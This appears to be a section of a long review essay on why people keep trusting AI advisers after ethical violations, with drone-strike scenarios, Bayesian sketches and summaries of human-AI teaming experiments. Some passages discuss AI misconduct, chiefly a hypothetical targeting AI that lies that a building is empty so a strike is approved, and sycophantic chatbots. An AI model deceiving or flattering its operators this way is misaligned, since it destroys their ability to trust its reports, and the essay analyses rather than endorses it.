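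But people can come to trust an adviser who agrees with them even if they have no wish to protect themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man is 80% sure he was right not to invite a friend to a party, and he asks a chatbot about it. A good adviser judges such questions correctly 90% of the time and a poor one 50%, and he thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be either. If the chatbot says he was right, the probability that it is a good adviser rises from 50% to about 60%. If it says he was wrong, the probability falls to about 34%. He ends up trusting a chatbot that says he was right much more than one that says he was wrong, but only because he already thought he was right.

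The results for real and imagined conflicts also count against this view. People should have more need to defend their own conduct than an imagined character's, so if they were rationalising, endorsement should have increased trust more in the live chat than in the imagined conflicts. It increased trust slightly less. This is only weak evidence against a self-protective motive, because the experiments differed in other ways. The live chat lasted eight rounds, which gave people more to judge the AI by than the single reply in the imagined conflicts, and the real conflicts were deliberately mild.

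Cheng and colleagues did not compare the endorsing and critical AIs with a neutral one, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The endorsing AI may therefore have gained trust, or the critical one may have lost it by being harsh. The experiments also mostly measured what people said they would do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people liked AI advice more than human advice, but that neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when an incentive was at stake.

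A chatbot that gives personal advice also differs from an AI teammate because it judges something the user has already done, whereas the unethical teammate does or recommends something wrong itself. The chatbot has no role in a shared task, and the user can ignore it without consequence. The officer's AI did not flatter her when it recommended killing twelve people, since she thought the strike was wrong. The experiments are closer to a case in which she approves the strike and the AI then assures her that she made the right decision. They suggest that she would then trust it a little more and be less willing to admit a mistake.

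### The replication of induced compliance

The prediction about free choice depends heavily on dissonance research, and the best recent test of that research had unfavourable results. After Festinger's early experiments, researchers mostly varied how free participants felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. They asked participants to write an essay against their own opinion, a method called induced compliance. Participants who felt free to refuse were expected to change their opinions more, because they could not blame the researcher for what they had written.

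In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They adapted a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, with only ten people in each group.

Students learned that their university was considering an unpopular policy, usually higher tuition fees. Two groups wrote arguments for the policy, but the researchers reminded only one group that its members could refuse. A third group got the same reminder and wrote about other policies.

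| | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the policy, with the reminder | 6.50 | +1.00 |
| Wrote for the policy, without the reminder | 4.44 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, with the reminder | 6.91 | +0.47 |

The reminder made people feel much freer but had almost no effect on their opinions. A small sample or one careless laboratory is unlikely to explain this. The researchers had calculated that 1,760 people would give them a 95% chance of detecting small effects, and even their smaller main analysis included 2,724. The results also did not differ significantly between laboratories.

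Writing in favour of the policy did make people support it more, by about half a point compared with writing about something else. They also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted while they wrote, as dissonance theory predicts. But the people who felt worst had the least favourable opinions of the policy afterwards, so nothing suggested that discomfort drove the change. Vaidis and colleagues point out that participants may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. They do not regard their results on discomfort as a decisive test of the theory, because they did not design the experiment to study discomfort.

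If these results carry over to the officer, an order to follow the AI would not make her less likely to defend it afterwards. But writing a report in favour of the strike might improve her opinion of the AI, whether or not she was free to refuse. The effect would probably be small, since the students still opposed the policy on the whole after arguing for it. An officer who had condemned the AI would probably still condemn it after writing her report.

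The replication covers only one method of studying dissonance, so it doesn't refute the experiment with the records. However, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to commentators on the replication, reports small samples and a lack of open research practices across the wider field. Dissonance may still explain some continued trust, but it supports the view less securely than its fame suggests.

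### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Participants who say that an unethical AI can still do its job may be giving their real reason for trusting it. A reason's convenience does not show that it is false, or that participants came up with it after they already trusted the AI. If researchers treat every good reason for trusting an AI as an excuse, no participant's answer could count against the view that continued trust is rationalisation.

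One way to tell a real reason from a rationalisation is to change the fact that the person cites. Suppose the accuracy of the AI's locations falls from 95% to 60%. If the officer stops asking for them, accuracy was probably a real reason for her trust. If she keeps asking and now says she values the AI for its speed, she was probably rationalising, unless speed really has become more important.

Focus group participants may also give reasons they do not believe. Cushman distinguishes people who only want to make their behaviour look better to others from people who come to believe their own story. A participant who has just spent a session with an unethical AI might defend it in front of the group to avoid looking foolish. The researchers would then have recorded an excuse from someone who might no longer trust the AI.

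The ratings from the missions also count against the view. Someone who needed to defend her work with the AI should have been reluctant to call the AI unethical, but participants did so readily and said that they trusted it less. A supporter of the view could reply that they had nothing to lose by condemning the AI, because they had not chosen it or approved what it did. But then they had little reason to rationalise, and something else probably explains their remaining trust. The view is more plausible for someone who has approved an AI's harmful recommendation, but participants in the experiments on unethical teammates were not in that position.

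## The view that people judge competence and ethics separately

An AI can be very good at finding launchers and have terrible principles, just as a ship's navigator who steals from the crew may still know where the rocks are. Someone who condemns the AI's principles but expects the next location it gives to be right may have judged it accurately. On this view, their trust doesn't need to be explained by automation bias or rationalisation.

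Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues for separate judgements with the example of a targeting AI much like the officer's. The system capably and reliably guides weapons to enemy vehicles but never checks whether civilians are nearby. Another system carries out fewer strikes because its designers built in safeguards. Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask which is more trustworthy, because the question puts several qualities on one scale. The answer also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while an army fighting another army might trust it a great deal.

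### Two beliefs and one bad recommendation

A hypothetical calculation shows how much information a single trust score can leave out. Suppose the officer is 90% sure that her AI is competent and 80% sure that it is ethically sound, and it then recommends the strike on the apartment block. How far her confidence in each belief should fall depends on how much more likely such a recommendation is if that belief is false than if it is true.

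She thinks that a competent AI would make a recommendation this bad in 10% of similar situations and an incompetent one in 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her new belief that the AI is competent:

(0.90 × 0.1) ÷ (0.90 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.2) = 0.09 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 0.82

She also thinks that an ethically sound AI would make such a recommendation in only 5% of these situations, perhaps through some error, and an unsound one in 50%. Her new belief that it is ethically sound is:

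(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.04 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 0.29

| | Before the recommendation | After the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the AI is competent | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Belief that the AI is ethically sound | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The officer's trust follows the evidence, but a researcher who saw only the average might suspect that automation bias or rationalisation had preserved so much of it.

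The average is also a poor guide to what she should do next. When she asks the AI for a location, only its competence matters, and she puts that at 0.82. When it recommends a strike, it needs to be both competent and ethically sound, and the probability of that is less than a quarter if the two qualities are unrelated. If the two scores were swapped, the average would still be 0.55, but she would be unwise to send a drone to a location the AI gave her.

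The two beliefs should also recover differently. Suppose a competent AI gives a correct location 95% of the time and an incompetent one 70%. After three more correct locations, the officer's belief that the AI is competent rises from 0.82 to 0.92, slightly above its starting value. Her belief that it is ethically sound stays at 0.29, because an ethically unsound AI can find launchers just as well. This resembles the result of the robot experiment by Air Force researchers in which only ratings of performance recovered.

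The calculation shows that a sensible person could respond this way, not that participants did. It is also only a sketch, because its two halves imply slightly different overall chances of a bad recommendation (11% and 14%), which a full model would have to reconcile. The result depends most on the assumption that the recommendation is weak evidence about competence. If the officer thought an incompetent AI would make such a recommendation 80% of the time instead of 20%, her probability that the AI is competent would fall to 0.53.

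### Whether people separate the two judgements

People seem to distinguish competence from character when they rate AI. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found that competence formed one dimension of people's trust, and benevolence and integrity together formed another. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) cites research in which social features of an interface affected ratings of benevolence without corresponding changes in ratings of ability or integrity. However, these findings don't establish that an ethical violation would lower moral trust without changing performance trust.

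Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, studied decisions closer to the officer's. Their 428 online participants played drone operators in a simulation. Some had to shoot down a drone carrying a bomb towards a football stadium and chose where it would crash. One set of options included an 83% chance of killing 34 people and a 51% chance of killing 87. Others chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory.

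Participants made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and had 30 seconds for each. Both experts were scripted and gave advice of the same quality. Participants then rated both from 0 to 7 on Malle and Ullman's questionnaire.

| | Human expert | AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | 5.15 | 5.66 |
| Moral trust | 5.00 | 4.46 |
| Overall trust | 5.11 | 5.36 |

Participants thought the AI was more capable and the human more morally trustworthy. Trust did not differ significantly depending on whether the expert only advised them or made a decision they could veto. Many participants also thought moral words did not apply to the AI. On average, about 121 people ticked "Does Not Fit" for each moral word when rating the AI, compared with about 45 when rating the human.

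These answers make the difference in moral trust less certain. Someone who ticked "Does Not Fit" for every moral word should have no moral trust score, but the comparison seems to include all 428 participants. The AI's moral trust scores also vary almost twice as much as the human's, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.2. Counting missing scores as zeros would explain both. If the analysis did this, the people who did rate the AI's morals may have rated them about as highly as the human's. The difference in performance trust does not have this problem, because few people ticked "Does Not Fit" for the AI on the performance words.

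Lower moral trust did not make participants rely less on the AI. At first, they rejected advice about half the time, whether it came from the AI or the human expert. By the fourth decision, they rejected the AI's advice 38% of the time and the human's 43%. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that confidence in the AI's capabilities outweighed doubts about its morals.

This finding supports the claim that people judge competence and ethics separately, but not that they judge them well. The experts gave advice of the same quality, so the advice gave participants no good reason to think that the AI was more capable. Participants were also deciding who would live or die, and an adviser's values ought to matter in such decisions. However, they may have treated the decisions as arithmetic, since each option was a number of people and a probability. The experts never gave clearly bad advice, so the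 experiment shows what people expect of an AI before a violation but didn't test what they think after one.

Those expectations may have changed since. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes an experiment in which 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct and more trustworthy than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. They were rating advice rather than a teammate, but the result weakens the assumption that people see AI as capable but amoral.

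People also let an AI inform a decision more readily than they let it make one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people saw how three AI advisers had responded to everyday dilemmas, then considered six new tasks, such as screening job candidates or responding to an apology. They declined to consult any of the advisers in 12% of their choices, but declined to let any of them act in 38%.

### Pilots who see themselves as parents

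Some people may keep even their moral trust in an AI after it acts unethically because they think it is still learning. Lopez and colleagues interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The pilots saw themselves as parents of a developing machine. They would feel responsible for its behaviour, and its unethical actions might not make them trust it less. Once they felt it had matured, though, the same actions would probably lower their trust.

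This can be reasonable, because bad behaviour is weaker evidence of an agent's values when the agent is still learning. Suppose the officer thinks that an immature AI with basically sound values would recommend such a strike 30% of the time, rather than 5%. With the other numbers unchanged, her belief that the AI is ethically sound falls from 0.80 to 0.71 instead of to 0.29. She takes the incident seriously without concluding that the AI has a bad character, as a parent might when a toddler hits another child.

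Wood recommends a similar attitude but compares the machine to a dog. A soldier who works with an autonomous system should think of herself as its handler rather than its user, and she is responsible for what happens when she uses it. Handlers and parents can both trust an agent with some tasks without treating it as a moral equal, but a handler doesn't expect a dog to take over responsibility one day, as parents expect of a child. Wood still hopes that people will eventually see these machines as collaborators.

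The parental story could also be an excuse. A pilot who wants to keep using a machine can describe each new violation as part of growing up. Against this reading, the pilots accept responsibility for what the machine does, whereas people who morally disengage often shift it elsewhere. But accepting responsibility in an interview is easier than accepting it after a strike has killed twelve people. Participants in Tolmeijer and colleagues' study did have to make decisions, and they felt no more responsible for collateral damage when their expert was an AI than when it was a human.

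The case for the pilots' patience depends on whether the machine is improving. A child can learn from being forgiven, but a targeting AI may improve only when somebody retrains it or changes its rules. If it recommends another strike on an occupied building after its developers say they have fixed the problem, the officer should start to doubt that it is merely immature. If no number of violations would change her mind, her trust no longer depends on how the AI behaves.

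The pilots also worried that they might not understand how the machine processes information. That could make it hard for them to tell when it has matured, so they could go on excusing it indefinitely. If the officer's AI is too immature to blame for its recommendations, it is probably also too immature to recommend strikes.

The 14 pilots interviewed described how they thought they would react, so the interviews cannot settle whether pilots would be this forgiving in practice. They do show that someone can have a reason for continued trust other than inattention or confidence in the machine's skill.

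### Explanations for disobedience and for lies

If people judge competence and ethics separately, an explanation should raise trust in an AI when it shows that an apparent fault was not one, and lower trust when it confirms the fault. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain*, found this kind of difference. Explaining why an AI teammate disobeyed a human's orders increased trust in it, but explaining why it lied reduced trust.

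If the officer orders a drone to fly north along a road and it flies east, she may not know whether it is malfunctioning, ignoring her or avoiding a missile that she has not seen. If it explains that it detected a missile, she may conclude that it is both competent and on her side. *Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a robot departed from a human operator's plan. Trust fell, but it fell less when the robot gave an explanation based on what it had observed. Participants who received this explanation did not lower their ratings of the robot's ability.

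An explanation helps much less after a lie. If the AI tells the officer that the apartment block is empty, and later explains that it lied because she would have refused the strike, she learns that the false report was deliberate. She also has little reason to believe the explanation, since the AI has just admitted to deceiving her.

Lying is also a problem for the view that people can safely trust an unethical AI to do its job. The officer can condemn an AI that openly recommends killing twelve civilians and still believe what it tells her about launchers. But if it lies to get its recommendations approved, she can no longer take its reports at face value, and her performance trust can survive only if she can check them another way, such as by sending a drone. Performance trust is therefore more likely to survive violations such as callousness than violations such as deceit.

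People cannot always tell whether an AI's fault is one of competence or ethics. Lyons and colleagues imagine a rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help and then passes by, because it is not authorised to leave its programmed route. The victim would probably think the robot had lied, but its developers had programmed it to make a promise it could not keep. A person who knew this might blame them rather than the robot.

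### When the task itself is moral

An AI's competence is easier to judge separately from its ethics when the two concern different tasks, such as finding a launcher and deciding whether to destroy it, than when the AI's job is to give moral advice.

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, asked people to read an illustrated story set in a coal mine. A train with failed brakes is about to hit a wall and kill four miners. A repairman can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner instead. He asks a human or robot assistant what to do, and the assistant advises him either to divert the train or to leave it alone. Participants then rated the assistant on Malle and Ullman's questionnaire.

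| | Advised diverting the train | Advised leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust, human and robot assistants together | 4.41 | 3.80 |
| Performance trust, human and robot assistants together | 4.91 | 4.03 |
| Performance trust, robot assistants only | 5.15 | 3.86 |

The advice changed performance trust at least as much as moral trust, although the story gave no other evidence about the assistant's skill. Participants may have taken a bad moral judgement as a sign that the assistant was generally incompetent. Or they may have thought that its job was to work out how to save the most lives, and that it did this badly when it advised letting four people die.

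These results suggest that the two-belief calculation does not fit every case. When an AI's only job is to recommend strikes, a terrible recommendation is evidence of poor performance as well as bad values. The officer can still trust her AI to find launchers because, unlike the readers of the story, she has seen it locate them correctly for weeks.

Of the 370 people in Starr and colleagues' study who read about a robot, 38.9% rejected the idea of blaming one, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The remaining participants may have been unusually likely to treat the robot's moral advice as a sign of what kind of agent it was. People who saw the robot as a mere machine might have separated its skill from its advice more easily.

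Competence can affect other judgements too. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports that people felt closer and more similar to a language model when it seemed competent. The officer might likewise think slightly better of her AI's character after it gives a run of correct locations, even though accuracy is no evidence of good character. Separate ratings of competence and ethics would not reveal this bias.

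People may need specific evidence to keep their judgements separate. In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four simulated drones that identified vehicles as enemy or friendly. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time, while the other three were always right. Students who received no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally. Those who knew each drone's accuracy and received feedback on their decisions gave ratings that matched the drones' reliability more closely.

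The experiment is only an analogy, because the students were comparing different drones rather than different qualities of one AI. It suggests that the officer can keep her moral objections from affecting her performance trust partly because she knows the AI's locations are right 95 times in 100. A participant who has known an AI for three short missions has much less evidence of this kind, and may rely on a general impression instead.

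### Disputed ethical standards

Participants may think some of the decisions that researchers score as violations are defensible. If they think the AI was right, they have no reason to trust it less, and their continued trust reflects disagreement with the researchers rather than bias.

Studies of sacrificing a few people to save more show how hard it is to decide in advance what counts as an ethical violation. Starr and colleagues' participants had more trust in an assistant who advised killing one miner to save four. But in the four studies described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, the 2,604 participants were especially wary of both human and AI advisers who gave utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total good. If an experimenter scripted such advice as the AI's violation, some participants would instead see it as a hard decision made well.

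This disagreement could also produce a misleading average. Imagine ten officers who all rate their trust in the AI at 6 out of 7. After the apartment-block recommendation, four think the strike is justified because the launcher threatens a town, and their trust stays at 6. The other six think it is wrong, and their trust falls to 2. The average is now 3.6, and most of it comes from the four who do not think the AI is unethical. Someone who saw only the average could conclude that everyone had kept some trust in an unethical AI.

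People may find a recommendation reasonable even if they reject it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used a questionnaire to identify which of two values each participant cared about more. Participants then chose which of three AI advisers they would ask about each of eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. They most often chose the adviser that appealed to the value they cared about more but recommended the option that seemed to conflict with it. They chose this adviser 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their value and the decision expected from it, and 29% for the one that matched only the decision.

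The researchers inferred the expected decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser they chose. The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would recommend. Even so, the result suggests that people can disagree with an adviser's conclusion and still value its advice. Suppose one AI recommended a strike because it ignored the twelve residents, and another gave great weight to their lives but predicted that the launcher would kill more people in the town. The officer could refuse both strikes and lose much less moral trust in the second AI.

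The violation in *Towards Ethical AI* was less open to dispute. Lyons and colleagues explain that the team had instructions to avoid collateral damage in an air strike, but the AI carried out a strike that caused a great deal of it. Participants could therefore see that something had gone wrong even if they did not share the researchers' view of civilian deaths. But their loss of trust is harder to interpret, because an AI that breaks an instruction is also undependable, so some of the trust they lost may have been performance trust.

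The focus group participants in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* kept their trust in the AI even though they seem to have agreed that it had acted badly, so disagreement about ethics cannot explain their trust either. But without a record of how well the AI had done its work, it is hard to say whether it deserved that trust.

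## Whether people follow AI advice about harming others

How people respond to an AI's advice can help us decide between explanations of why they keep trusting it. If they merely fail to check the advice, they should reject bad advice once they see the facts. If they defer to the AI, they will follow bad advice even after seeing the facts. If they use advice reasonably, they will rely on it more when they are unsure and less when they learn something bad about its source. If ethical violations simply break trust, they should ignore an adviser whose morals they have reason to suspect.

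Researchers have tested AI advice about killing, about favouring a friend and about sacrificing one person to save several. Most of the AI advisers were unreliable, suspect or one-sided but had not committed an earlier violation, so the participants' situation differed somewhat from the officer's.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to fly a simulated drone to 12 places and decide at each one whether to fire a missile. Participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants could look at it for as long as they liked while trying to remember which symbol it had carried.

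Participants answered "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot partner then gave its opinion, and participants answered and rated their confidence again, and chose whether to fire. The robot had told them that it could process such images but might make mistakes, and that the decisions were theirs. It actually could not process images, and was programmed to agree with them on half of the trials and disagree on the other half, regardless of the right answer. Participants never found out whether their answers were right.

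The researchers wanted participants to take the task seriously, so they showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect the innocent by never firing.

In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a wall. In the second, 423 people met one of three virtual robots online.

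| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's *Study*, a news item about the research, gives rounded figures for the drop in accuracy, from about 70% to about 50%. This drop was in the trials where the robot disagreed. People hardly ever changed their answer when it agreed, so their accuracy across all 12 decisions probably fell by less.

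The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identification 65.1% of the time when the machine showed its answers in a text box, compared with 67.9% for the expressive humanoid. Participants' doubt seems to have mattered more. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer had given it an average confidence of 66, while those who changed it had given it 49. After changing, their average confidence was 48, so they had adopted the robot's answer without becoming convinced of it. People also gave up the answer "enemy" more readily than the answer "ally", which suggests that the robot could dissuade them from killing more easily than it could persuade them to kill.

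Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their answers more often. In the second experiment, they also rated how well the robot and they themselves could do the task, from 1 to 5, giving the robot 3.8 and themselves 2.9 on average. Those who rated the robot further above themselves changed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not only to conform. However, participants gave these ratings after the task. Someone who had already changed several answers had a motive to call the robot intelligent, as the rationalisation view would predict, so the ratings may be partly a result of following the robot.

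### Whether it was reasonable to follow the robot

If participants really believed that the robot was better at the task, following it made sense. Suppose a participant expects to be right 65% of the time and expects the robot to be right 80% of the time, and that they make their errors independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the robot is:

(0.80 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) = 0.28 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 0.68

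She should change her answer. Her mistake is to think that the robot is right 80% of the time when it is only guessing.

Frequent disagreement was weak evidence that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it might have led people to realise this. A participant who was right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that was right 90% of the time on about 4 trials out of 12, and with a guessing robot on about 6. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely with the guessing robot, and she did not know her own accuracy, so she could hardly have worked out from the disagreements that the robot was faulty.

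Participants also had little reason to believe that the robot was good at the task. The robot had told them it could process the images, and they probably assumed that researchers would not give them a useless partner. An officer may make the same assumption about a system her army has bought.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about failure to check, because participants had nothing to check. They did follow the robot against their own judgement, as in strong automation bias, but that judgement rested on an uncertain memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. The results best fit reasonable use of advice under uncertainty, although participants began with far too high an opinion of the robot.

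Research for the Australian Army also suggests that AI's influence depends on how uncertain people are. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, participants chose whether to shoot, with or without help from an AI that interpreted what was in view. The AI made no significant difference to their choices in straightforward situations, where they felt confident in their own perceptions.

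Holbrook and colleagues propose requiring people to deliberate before they see an AI's recommendation, a method that has reduced overtrust in a healthy-meal planning task. But their own participants recorded an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deliberation may help more in tasks that give people more information to reason about.

The robot's advice was unreliable rather than unethical. It told participants who was in the picture, never that killing civilians was acceptable, and its stated aim was the same as theirs. If they had discovered that it was guessing, they would have had good reason to withdraw their performance trust, but no reason to think that it gave civilians too little weight. By contrast, the officer's AI counts the residents correctly and still recommends the strike.

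The result still matters to her, because she relies on the AI for facts, such as whether a building is occupied.

### An algorithm that imitated criminals

In *Zombies in the Loop*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) gave people a reason to doubt an adviser's morals. The 1,593 participants imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger. In one version, they were recruiters who thought the stranger was better suited to a job but felt obligated to their friend. In the others, they were prosecutors choosing which of two suspicious firms to raid, or health officials choosing who would get the next place on a list for donated kidneys.

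An adviser told each participant that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers' software picked the advice at random, and the algorithms described to participants did not exist. Participants then marked their inclination on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger). Krügel and colleagues counted any answer below 50 as choosing the friend.

| Adviser | Chose the friend when told it was acceptable | Chose the friend when told it was unacceptable | Effect of the advice on the 100-point scale |
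|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 43% | 23% | 16.0 |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 34% | 20% | 12.8 |
| Algorithm whose basis was unknown | 32% | 21% | 11.0 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 17.5 |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | 1.6 (not significant) |

People ignored the criminal's advice, but the algorithm that imitated criminals influenced them about as much as an impartial human did. This fits poorly with the view that moral suspicion stops people from relying on machines. It also fits poorly with the view that people use advice reasonably, because a reasonable person should give an adviser less weight after learning that its source is dubious. Deference explains the result better, since participants had read the reason for doubt and followed the advice anyway. Some may have read it without thinking about it, although the researchers had already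 excluded the roughly 20% of people who failed a comprehension question.

The comparison with the human criminal has several limitations. The criminal offered one person's opinion, whereas the algorithm drew on the judgements of many criminals, whose individual quirks might cancel out. Krügel and colleagues also accept that criminals may know what is right and not do it. They tested the algorithm first and the human criminal afterwards, rather than assigning people at random to one or the other. Nearly two-thirds of the people advised by the criminal were men, compared with about two-fifths of those advised by the algorithm. The difference between the two advisers remained when the researchers adjusted for sex, age and several attitudes, but other differences between the groups could have affected it.

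Advice from the algorithm that imitated criminals also seems to have changed the choice of only about one person in five, since 36% chose the friend after one kind of advice and 15% after the other.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning may partly explain the result. A choice between friendship and duty is unpleasant, so people may welcome advice that settles it and assume that the adviser is sound, which would be close to rationalisation. But if participants mainly wanted permission to help a friend, advice to help should have influenced them more than advice not to. The study had no group that decided without advice, so the researchers could not tell which kind of advice had the effect.

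About three-quarters of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but more than half thought most other participants would not have. People who say they are merely using an AI's advice may therefore be relying on it more than they realise. Members of Textor and colleagues' focus groups, who described how they would treat the AI, may also not have known how much it had already influenced them.

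These participants were deciding whom to hire, who should receive a kidney or where to send the police. The advice was not outrageous either, since many people would forgive a recruiter for hiring a friend. An officer who reads a recommendation to kill twelve civilians has a much stronger reason to object, because he can object to the killing as well as to the source of the recommendation.

### Military cadets as drone operators

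Adriana Salatino and colleagues studied a situation closer to the officer's in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one.

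An earlier pilot shows how such a task can create a moral conflict. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) gave 31 Belgian cadets a simulated radar display with many groups of allies and at most one enemy. An enemy left alone would kill five allies. Attacking it carried a 10% to 50% chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 nearby allies. For example, a 20% chance of killing 20 allies is an expected loss of four, so attacking would kill slightly fewer allies on average than holding fire. At 40%, the expected loss is eight, and holding fire is better.

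The cadets first had only basic help in judging distances. In later blocks of trials, they also had either a scale showing the risk to allies or a system recommending the option with the lower expected loss. The kind of help did not significantly affect how often they attacked. They chose the option with the lower expected loss in 95.8% of trials with recommendations, 92.6% with the risk scale and 94.1% with basic help. Only the difference between recommendations and the risk scale was significant. Following the recommendations was sensible here because they were correct by this measure.

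In the 2025 experiment, the AI's values affected what cadets did. If the situations were otherwise alike, an aggressive and a conservative AI could not both have been giving the best advice. The cadets who followed them were letting the AI's values partly replace their own, which looks more like deference. But they may not have thought either AI was unethical. In a task like the pilot's, where holding fire also leads to deaths, an aggressive recommendation can seem defensible, and a cadet who is unsure may reasonably give it some weight.

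Salatino and colleagues also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing things through one's own actions. People who feel they caused something tend to underestimate the time between their action and its effect, so in the pilot the cadets estimated the delay between pressing a key and hearing a tone. This measure indicated less agency in morally difficult situations in the pilot, but more in the 2025 experiment. AI support did not affect the measure in the pilot.

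The cadets' own ratings of responsibility were more consistent. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average in the pilot fell from 84 with basic help to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with recommendations. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers rated their responsibility at 75 without an AI and 69 with one. They had either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision, and felt slightly less responsible when they had 4. But a person can feel less responsible without deciding differently, as in the pilot, where responsibility fell while the rate of attacks stayed about the same.

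The most direct evidence on bad advice comes from *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint that seems to describe the same time-pressure experiment or a closely related one. Some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong, but AI support still made cadets and officers more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. Time pressure did not strengthen this effect.

If participants had followed bad advice mainly because they had no time to check it, time pressure should have made them follow it more often. The result therefore counts against a simple failure to check, although a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate effect. Participants also adjusted their sense of responsibility when the AI was wrong, which suggests that they noticed its errors. However, in the experiment with 36 people, participants saw a picture of the outcome before they rated their responsibility,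 so they may have noticed an error only after the attack. Deference is a plausible explanation of these results, but participants may just as well have failed to check the advice.

These tasks also allow only two choices, attack or hold fire. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decision-making, points out that real dilemmas are rarely this limited. The officer could wait until the launcher leaves the apartment block, for example. Someone who would defer to the AI when both options are bad might not when she can look for a third.

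### Resistance to military AI

Other military research found that people resisted an AI's recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a detailed replica of an AI targeting system. According to its abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice more than its quality warrants. The aversion was strongest when collateral damage was high. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

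This seems to contradict Holbrook and colleagues' findings, but their participants could not tell from the picture whether the robot was right. An estimate of collateral damage gives people their own reason to refuse, even if they trust everything else the AI tells them. People may therefore accept an AI's factual claims when they cannot check them, but resist recommendations whose harm they can see. This would explain the officer's behaviour well, but fits less well with the cadets who followed morally questionable recommendations.

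If someone refuses an AI's recommendation to carry out a strike with high collateral damage, and would also refuse it from a human analyst, they are objecting to the strike rather than showing aversion to algorithms.

Too much resistance to AI advice can also kill civilians. Kahn gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. If the officer became so suspicious of her AI that she ignored everything it told her, she might ignore a correct warning that a building was occupied.

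### Arguments from real language models

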